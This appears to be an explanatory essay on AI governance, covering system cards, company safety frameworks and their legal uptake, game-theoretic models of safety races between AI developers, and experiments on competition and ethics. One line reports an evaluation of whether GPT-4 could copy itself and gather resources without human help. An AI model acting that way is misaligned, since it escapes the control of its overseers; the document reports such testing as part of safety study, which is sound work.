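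By February 2022, Meta regarded model cards as a broadly accepted but incomplete standard. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), it explained that one product might use an image classifier to flag harmful posts while another used the same classifier to recommend posts. A card about the classifier alone would not show this difference. Meta therefore published a prototype "system card" for the whole process that ranks posts in an Instagram feed.

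OpenAI also adopted the term "system card", using it for a report on its image generator DALL·E 2 (linked from the *DALL·E 3 System Card*) and then for a much longer one on GPT-4. The GPT-4 card cited both model cards and system cards as inspiration. It compared an early version of the model, which had few safeguards, with the version OpenAI launched. It also reported that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources without human help, based on a preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

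The system card kept the model card's central idea, that a developer should publish a product's limits along with the product, but not its brevity or common format. Fairness between groups, the main subject of the model card, became one of twelve areas of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and privacy. OpenAI also said it had "cherry picked" the card's examples to illustrate particular concerns, so readers could not use them to work out how often the model failed. When each developer chooses its own tests, a buyer will struggle to compare two companies' models in the way Mitchell and colleagues intended. OpenAI was still publishing system cards in April 2026, when it released the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

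### The safety framework

A system card describes what a company found but does not oblige the company to act on it. Safety frameworks were meant to add that obligation. The idea came from ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's testing team, which later became the independent non-profit METR. Anthropic credited the team when it published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023.

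Anthropic loosely based its policy on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. AI Safety Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and Level 2 covered the language models of the day. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or if it showed low-level autonomy. Each level required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic would have to pause if a model reached a level before those safeguards were ready. The company left Level 4 undefined but promised to write the safeguards for it before its models reached Level 3. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive said he had spent 10–20% of his working time on the policy for three months.

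OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which Axios described in *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk, both before and after adding safeguards. It would deploy only models rated medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. This limited iterative deployment, since OpenAI was promising not to release a model it still rated high, even to learn from its public use.

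Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described regular tests that would give warning before a model reached a "critical capability level". A warning would lead to a plan for reducing the risk that also took the model's benefits into account. The announcement did not mention a pause. One critic responded to the six-page document with a piece titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

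Four days later, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined them afterwards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore had not, ten months after the original deadline. Three of the original signatories, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, are not on METR's list.

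METR also checked each framework for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
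| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that aim to draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere has only four. Every company reserved the right to change its policy, but a third set no conditions for halting development. The least common element, trying to draw out a model's full ability, is also important because a company that skips it may underestimate the model and not notice that it has crossed a threshold. Naver promised at Seoul to set thresholds, but METR found none in its framework.

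These counts are generous, since METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strict it was. METR credited xAI with thresholds, but xAI wrote only that it "may utilize" them. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability might not count if a rival's model already offered it.

The companies also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. Most cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. *Frontier risk and preparedness* included persuasion in OpenAI's original plans, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* later announced that OpenAI was moving it to other policies. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, covers harmful manipulation.

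### From company policy to law

The EU's code of practice and California's Senate Bill 53 both made safety frameworks something governments could demand. METR quotes the relevant passages. Under the code, a company must define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Like Anthropic's promise to define each safety level before its models reached the one below, this requires the company to plan for a more dangerous model than the one it has.

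Under Senate Bill 53, a framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for both sets of rules and for New York's RAISE Act.

California kept the published framework and required companies to follow it, but the law's passage on thresholds does not set a limit on acceptable danger. The strictness of the requirement therefore depends on what each company writes. If a company's framework includes no conditions for halting development, the duty to follow it does not add any.

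### Testing the race to the top

When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it hoped that wide adoption would create a "race to the top", in which "competitive incentives are directly channeled into solving safety problems". The reasoning is that a company that cannot train its next model until it has better safeguards has a commercial reason to build them quickly. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would introduce similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws. Amodei extended the idea to governments at the UK summit, saying that companies and countries could build on each other's frameworks.

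The commercial incentive to finish safeguards early depends on the pause, because a company that can release its model without them won't release it any sooner by finishing them early. The policy seems to have worked within Anthropic for a time. Anthropic (2026) reported that needing to meet its Level 3 standard led it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It activated the Level 3 safeguards in May 2025. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, but the company names a specific safeguard and the rule that prompted it.

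The incentive was always weaker across the industry, because four of the twelve frameworks had no conditions for halting development. Anthropic then dropped its own pause commitment in February 2026, arguing that some promises made sense only if rivals matched them.

Anthropic has fairly good evidence that rivals imitated it. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", which is accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, but slightly understates the eight months Google DeepMind took. Williams and Freund also judge that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Rivals copied the basic structure, in which a company tests for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards if it finds any, but were slower to copy the arrangements for enforcing it. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented in detail a role like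 that of a risk executive.

According to Anthropic, some companies it did not name also introduced classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons. This would be the best evidence of a race to the top, because classifiers are working safeguards and not just policy documents. But those companies' models may have been approaching the same dangerous abilities at about the same time, in which case the companies would have needed similar safeguards anyway.

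Government pressure is the main rival explanation, and the dates support it. In September 2023, the month Anthropic released its policy, the British technology secretary asked leading companies to publish their safety policies ahead of the summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, including "responsible capability scaling". Six companies published their answers on 27 October. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) shows that OpenAI was by then developing its Preparedness Framework and describing it in a paper for the summit. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, Google DeepMind released its framework the week before the Seoul summit and planned to discuss it there. Dragan and colleagues said the framework followed "Responsible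 Capability Scaling", which was the British government's term, not Anthropic's.

METR's figures also support this. Its first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. METR added the other nine after the Seoul promise had given companies a deadline.

Imitation still explains much of the content. ARC Evals and Anthropic had worked out the design before the summits, and the British government's version closely resembled it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the British request, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea. Most likely, Anthropic and ARC Evals supplied the design and governments persuaded other companies to use it.

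The evidence that companies acted because they expected regulation is weaker. The British government said that the processes it suggested were not mandatory, and the first binding rules on frameworks came only in 2025. A minister's request and a public promise with a deadline may have been enough to make companies act. The promise also required little of companies that already had a framework. OpenAI said at the time that the Seoul commitments aligned with steps it had already taken.

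If companies copy each other's policies, they can also copy changes that weaken them. Williams and Freund worried that others would treat Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also welcomed a new clause in which Anthropic promised a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if those were more effective and cost about the same. This clause can only raise standards, but it doesn't cover safeguards that cost much more.

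### Who writes the first version

Companies that write the first standard have an advantage when legislators write the law, and some openly hoped for this influence. Amodei described policies like Anthropic's as a prototype for regulation, though not a substitute for it, and said that he did not want governments to copy Anthropic's word for word. The danger is that legislators may adopt the companies' choice of subjects and leave out whatever the companies preferred not to discuss. The nine elements that METR found in company frameworks include neither the treatment of data workers nor results broken down by race and sex. Other laws can cover such matters, as the EU's AI Act does for hiring systems. In 2022, Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford research centre on AI models, welcomed the practices from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs but called for more voices from academia, industry and civil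 society, because he thought the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

The usual reply is that regulators did not know enough to set standards before companies did. In October 2023 the British government conceded, in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, that nobody had yet established best practices for the safety of frontier models. The document it published that day drew partly on existing company practices. By 2026 even Anthropic had found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but slower laboratory studies did not settle whether the models were dangerous. A legislature that had fixed exact thresholds in 2023 would probably have got them wrong.

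That is a good reason to let companies experiment, but it does not show that companies had to do all the drafting. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had the idea first. A legislature can also require an independent audit or a named executive responsible for risk without knowing the right thresholds. This kind of governance is where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between the typical framework and the best existing practice. They suggest that AI companies could borrow much of it from older industries.

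## Why competition gives a company reason to cut safety

A company can want the whole industry to be careful and still earn more by cutting safety itself. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they said that no company could risk slowing down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

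### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies are developing similar models, and each must decide whether to finish its safety work or cut it to release sooner. If both finish it, each gains 3. If only one cuts it, that company reaches customers first and gains 4, while the other gains 1. If both cut it, neither gets ahead and both sell riskier products, so each gains 2.

Cutting safety is a dominant strategy because a company gains more by doing it whether or not its rival does. It gains 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival also cuts safety. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies cut safety and gain 2 each, though each would have gained 3 if both had been careful.

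The table shows one company's gains in this game and in two variations of it.

| What the company does | Gain if its rival is careful | Gain if its rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Cuts safety (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 2 |
| Cuts safety, and customers punish a lone cutter | 2.5 | 2 |
| Cuts safety, and pays a penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If customers avoid the less safe of two products, a company that cuts safety while its rival is careful might gain only 2.5. Being careful is then the best response to a careful rival, but cutting safety is still the best response to a rival that cuts it. The situation is therefore stable if both companies are careful or if both cut safety, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it gains 3p + (1 − p) on average from being careful and 2.5p +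 2(1 − p) from cutting safety, so being careful is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 1.5 for cutting safety makes care the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. A company that cuts safety alone gains 2.5, the same as when customers are wary. But the penalty also applies when both companies cut safety, whereas customers can't punish both by switching between them.

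These differences affect what a voluntary commitment can achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that believes its rival's promise still gains 1 by breaking its own, so exchanging promises does not remove the incentive to cut safety. With wary customers, promises can work if each company has good enough evidence that the other is keeping its word, which outside evaluators could supply. A legal penalty works even between companies that distrust each other, if enforcement is reliable. Cutting safety is worth 1 more than being careful, so a penalty of 1.5 deters a company only if it expects to be caught more than two-thirds of the time.

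Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies also compete repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each company is careful until it notices that the other has cut safety, and then cuts safety itself in every later round. A company that cuts secretly gains an extra 1 per round until its rival notices and loses 1 per round afterwards. If each company values the next round at 80% of the current one, secret cutting leaves it worse off overall when the rival notices after three rounds, but better off when the rival takes four. Fast detection can therefore partly substitute for a penalty.

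It is hard to tell from companies' statements which game they are in. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). But even in a prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather they both took care than both cut safety. It would be more revealing to know whether a company would keep its safeguards if it were sure that its rivals would keep theirs and that nobody would notice if it dropped its own.

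### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let any number of teams choose how much safety to give up. Their model has five rules:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins by building the first AI.
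4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no effect on this.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds.

Enmity (e) is 0 when a team doesn't care who wins and 1 when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of the safety scale. If μ is 10, even a team that drops every precaution will rarely change its place in the race.

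Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win. On the other hand, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

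s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n).

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams cut safety more, but the most capable team still wins.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so its AI would succeed with a probability below s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e before the second team has reason to challenge it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, that limit is only 0.3.

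These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, each added team makes the others less likely to win, so they have less to lose by making their own AI riskier. Greater enmity between teams adds danger by making it more important to beat the others. Information about capability also adds danger, because a team that learns it is weak, or a leader that learns its rival is close, has a new reason to cut safety.

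Two of these effects have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are unlikely to all be weak. Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but knowing everyone's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when teams know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own.

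All the results also depend on the assumptions that the race has one finish line and one winner, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that every precaution slows a team down. Only the winning team can cause harm in the model, whereas a real company could cause serious harm with the second-best AI system on the market. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Its percentages are useful for comparing different kinds of race, but they are not forecasts.

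The finding on information is probably the most fragile. In the 2013 model, the highest score wins however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, varied how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, and found that public information is less risky than private information except when small leads are highly decisive. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close.

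### Models in which companies can respond

Information can also help because it lets companies react to each other, which the teams in the 2013 model cannot do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, while each company can advance at any speed from 0 to 1. Once the leading company is ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A company's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

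A company "paces" if it advances only as fast as safety research. If both companies pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) compared with a race, because its rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. A company that paces alone gives up (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these figures are 0.5 and 1, and the result depends on where the rate of disaster falls:

- Below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain pacing, and each expects to earn more if both race, even allowing for the disaster.
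- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the game with wary customers.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.

If safety research speeds up to g = 0.75, both cut-offs fall by half, so companies would slow down at lower levels of risk. The cut-offs include only the companies' own losses, so a risk too small to make them slow down could still be far too large for everybody else.

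Pacing between the two cut-offs depends on each company seeing what the other is doing. If a company can hide its progress for a period L, it can build a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing breaks down in much of this range once that delay is too long. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay. Hidden progress is a serious practical concern because a developer's best internal models can be well ahead of the ones it sells.

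Transparency does not always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a company that stops can never restart, then adds the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If the companies have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder, because each company would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

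The number of companies also matters in newer models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This could happen, as Askell and colleagues had described, if a company considers its own system worse than none but expects a rival's to be worse still.

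Rivalry is only part of the pressure, since a company without rivals could still be impatient for future profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into this impatience, a hazard that all companies share, and the contest between them.

### Better safety research, riskier products

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives a reason to doubt that cheaper or better safety methods would reduce the danger. In their model, two states choose between waiting, using a safer version of a technology, and using a more powerful version that is more likely to cause a shared disaster. Making the powerful version safer also makes it more tempting to use, an effect known as risk compensation.

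Suppose a company can release a modest model with a 1% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance, and chooses the modest one. Researchers then reduce the powerful model's risk to 5%. If that is low enough for the company to switch, the risk of disaster rises from 1% to 5%. Reducing the powerful model's risk further, to 0.5%, would leave everyone safer than at the start. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore this problem in cases where every developer learns about a safety breakthrough. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough without attention to how developers use it.

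*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, presents a model in which subsidies for a safety-conscious developer reliably make a race safer only if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its rivals.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2019) drops the assumption that teams calculate their best strategy. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread because others copy them. Safe teams give up some of their payoff to take precautions and advance more slowly than unsafe teams, which risk a setback that hurts only themselves. When the finish is near, teams that ignore safety tend to win and society is worse off. When it is far away, society benefits from more risk-taking under some conditions, and forcing every team to be safe would then do harm.

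*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a later paper in the same line of research, found that punishing unsafe teams could slow useful innovation, while rewarding safe ones avoided that problem in several scenarios.

Fernández Domingos and Han extended the approach to strategies that depend on what a rival does, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of their game. Unsafe work moves a company forward by 1.5 steps per round instead of 1 and always pays more in that round. The race lasts nine rounds on average. At the end, a company that worked unsafely may lose everything it has earned, and each unsafe round adds to that risk. In the evolutionary model, fear of falling behind can sustain unsafe work even though the danger falls on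 the company itself. (The experiment put the same choices to human players.)

### When safety is good business

Most industries do not race to the bottom on safety, even where speed is valuable. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, give the example of pharmaceutical companies. They argue that companies in established industries avoid such a race because their own safety failures are expensive. Customers pay less for products they know to be unsafe, accidents damage reputations, victims can sue and regulators can impose fines.

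Each of these can change the numbers in the two-company game. Customers who prefer safe products reduce both the gain from being the only company to cut safety and the loss from being the only careful one. Liability reduces the gain from cutting safety even when everyone does it. Askell and colleagues add that many people who run or work for AI companies care about more than profit, and that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

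They also explain why these incentives may be weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a complex model, just as airline passengers can't inspect aviation software, and even the developer may misjudge it. Many of the people harmed will not be customers. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. If a company worth $20 billion causes $200 billion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth, so the rest does little to deter it.

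Still, Askell and colleagues think that cooperation is often in companies' own interest. They list five things that make it more likely:

- confidence that others will cooperate;
- a large gain if everyone does;
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone;
- a small gain for one that takes advantage of the others;
- a bad outcome if nobody cooperates.

Companies can influence several of these by sharing safety research or letting outsiders observe their work, and they can agree on safety while competing on everything else. Moving first may also be less valuable than they think. According to research cited by Askell and colleagues, late entrants often have the advantage because they can learn from the leader's work and mistakes. But OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT caused considerable alarm at Google, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this research.

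*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, challenges the prisoner's dilemma more directly by disputing the assumption of racing's supporters that it is the best choice whatever the other side does. They argue that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. Their argument is strongest for dangers that would also harm the winner. It gives a company much less reason not to cut corners on privacy or bias, where other people suffer most of the harm.

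### The argument for staying at the front

Some people who worry about a race conclude that careful companies should join it. Amodei makes this case for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that if Anthropic did not build powerful AI, the world would lose the benefits or authoritarian states would get the technology instead. A careful company that succeeds commercially could also start the race to the top that Anthropic hoped for in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that when many organisations can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how they build it.

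The argument that a company can raise safety standards by competing depends on the company being near the front, because rivals have little reason to match the safety practices of a company that is not taking their customers. A leading developer can also study the most capable models before others have them. Safety frameworks spread after 2023, which gives the argument some support, although government pressure explains much of that spread.

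Critics object that this reasoning could justify almost any release. If a company needs to be at the front to have influence, and each new model keeps it there, then every launch serves safety, even one for which the company skipped some tests. Every competitor can also say that others will go ahead anyway. In the two-company game, a company that reasons this way cuts safety because it expects its rival to, and if both companies reason this way, both cut, as each expected. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* disputes the use of this arms-race argument to dismiss slowing down.

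Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei therefore leads a company that profits if he concludes that its participation makes the world safer, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

The race models give the argument mixed support. In the table for the 2013 model, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53% when every team knows the others' capabilities. A strong second-placed company also shortens the leader's lead, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. But all the teams in that model have the same goals, so it cannot represent a newcomer that cares more about avoiding disaster than the others. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a close race can even be safer than one in which a capable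 and hostile rival is slightly behind and willing to gamble. A careful company therefore makes the race safer only if its caution outweighs the extra speed it causes in others, which is very difficult to measure.

The argument would constrain a company's releases if the company said in advance what would make it hold a model back, and let outsiders check. Amodei partly did this in September 2026, when he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, whatever its rivals did. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would be the one to judge that.

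In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. Lifland therefore accepts part of the case for staying ahead, but only after seriously trying to find out whether China would stop.

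## What experiments and older industries show about ethics under competition

The race models show what companies would do if they followed their incentives. Experiments can test whether people behave worse when they compete, and older industries have left long records of what companies did under pressure. None of this evidence comes from AI companies, so its relevance depends on how closely their situation matches the ones researchers studied.

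### Competition and the price of ethics

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition causes. It assumes that a business owner values ethical conduct and will pay for it, but buys less of it as income falls. Suppose a factory makes $100,000 a year and its owner gives up $20,000 of that to avoid employing children. If rivals hire children and cut their prices, the factory's profit might fall to $15,000. The owner can then no longer afford the same choice, even with the same values.

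Competition for investors can have a similar effect. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, many young companies paid their running costs by issuing shares, so they needed a high share price to survive. Shleifer argues that this gave them a strong reason to exaggerate their earnings.

Shleifer thinks moral pressure works best on companies with profits to spare. Protesters can persuade Nike not to use child labour because its brand lets it charge more, but a subcontractor without those profits may go out of business if it stops. Regulation is also less effective when companies compete by cutting costs, especially where enforcement is weak.

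Even so, Shleifer expects competition to promote ethical behaviour in the long run. It makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through law enforcement. Their views of what is ethical may also improve. These changes happen across whole countries over decades, so they would do little for people harmed in the meantime.

Other economists are less worried about the short run. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) presents a model in which intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge actions by their consequences, though it may lower the standards of non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers.

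### The mouse experiment

In the best-known laboratory test, *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people money in exchange for the death of a mouse. The deaths were real, though the mice were left over from animal research and would have been killed anyway. The researchers bought and cared for those that participants saved.

Some participants made a single choice between €10 and the mouse's life, and 46% of the 124 took the money. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 72% were willing to accept €10 or less. In markets with many traders, the price of a mouse's life fell much further. Falk and Szech found only small differences between markets and individual choices when the goods had no moral significance.

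Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, replied that the results should be read in exactly the opposite way. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, identified a more specific problem: the individuals chose once, while the traders had ten rounds. They ran a new experiment in Zurich that separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. Participants who took the money cancelled a donation of 60 Swiss francs rather than killing a mouse. The donation was about enough to pay for one leprosy patient's surgery in India.

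The table shows how many were willing to take 10 francs or less.

| Setting | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bartling and colleagues reproduced the original gap between individuals and market traders when individuals had one round and traders had ten. When both groups had the same number of rounds, they found no significant difference between them.

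Part of the effect of repetition comes from the counting method, because the ten-round figures use each person's lowest price in any round. With each person's median price instead, the figures fall to about 57% in both settings, still well above the one-round results. The increase came entirely from people who changed their minds between rounds. They may have felt that a generous choice in one round entitled them to a selfish one in another, though the experiment was not designed to test this. Bartling and colleagues caution that other kinds of market might still erode moral values.

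### Forty-five experiments on one question

To avoid relying on a single design, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design online experiments, each with a competitive version and a version without competition. They randomly chose 45 of the submitted designs and ran them with 18,123 participants in total.

The designs varied a lot. In one, participants solved puzzles and earned £0.10 for each correct answer they reported. The competitive version added a £0.70 bonus for reporting a higher score than a rival, so lying could help a participant win. In another, people competed for a £10 prize in a dull computer task and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

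Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If behaviour in both groups follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The effect also varied greatly between designs. After allowing for chance, Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would *improve* behaviour in roughly 30% of designs. When they analysed every experiment the same way, seven gave at least suggestive evidence of harm, two gave similar evidence of a benefit, and 36 were inconclusive. Any single experiment, including the mouse study, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

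The average is somewhat fragile. The half of the designs that other teams rated higher gave no clear evidence of an effect. In four designs, participants dropped out at different rates in the two versions, and allowing for this reduces the overall effect to about 0.07. But the researchers registered their plans in advance and reported every design they ran, so selective publication cannot explain the result.

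The participants were also competing online against strangers for small sums. In 26 of the designs, behaving badly could help a person win, which is the kind of competition that matters most for AI safety. The effect was not reliably larger in those designs, but the study had limited power to detect a difference.

### Garages that sell a pass

Real businesses have more at stake. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages and other licensed sites in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could attract drivers by being lenient but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a garage that lost a driver could also lose years of repair work.

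Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the type of car, its age and mileage, and the neighbourhood. About 7% of cars failed, so the unadjusted increase would mean about 70 fewer failures per 100,000 cars, a 1% drop from 7,000.

Bennett and colleagues never saw anyone cheat, so they looked for patterns that only cheating would easily explain:

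- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
- The effect was about 0.25 points for cars from before 2001, which were easier to pass falsely under the testing rules, and roughly zero for newer ones.
- Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

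The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) compares the results of over 15 million inspections of older vehicles before and after new competitors arrived. Pass rates at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, they rose by about 5 points, from 90%, so about half as many cars failed. Air pollution rose by about 20% in the areas that gained a competitor, but traffic accidents did not measurably increase.

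Most of the damage came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already faced plenty of competition. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competing companies, they also found almost no effect. They recommend giving each area a single inspection company and making companies compete for the contract instead of for drivers.

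Large manufacturers cheat as well. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that used more reliable data than laboratory tests could provide and found that carmakers cheated more where competition was fiercer.

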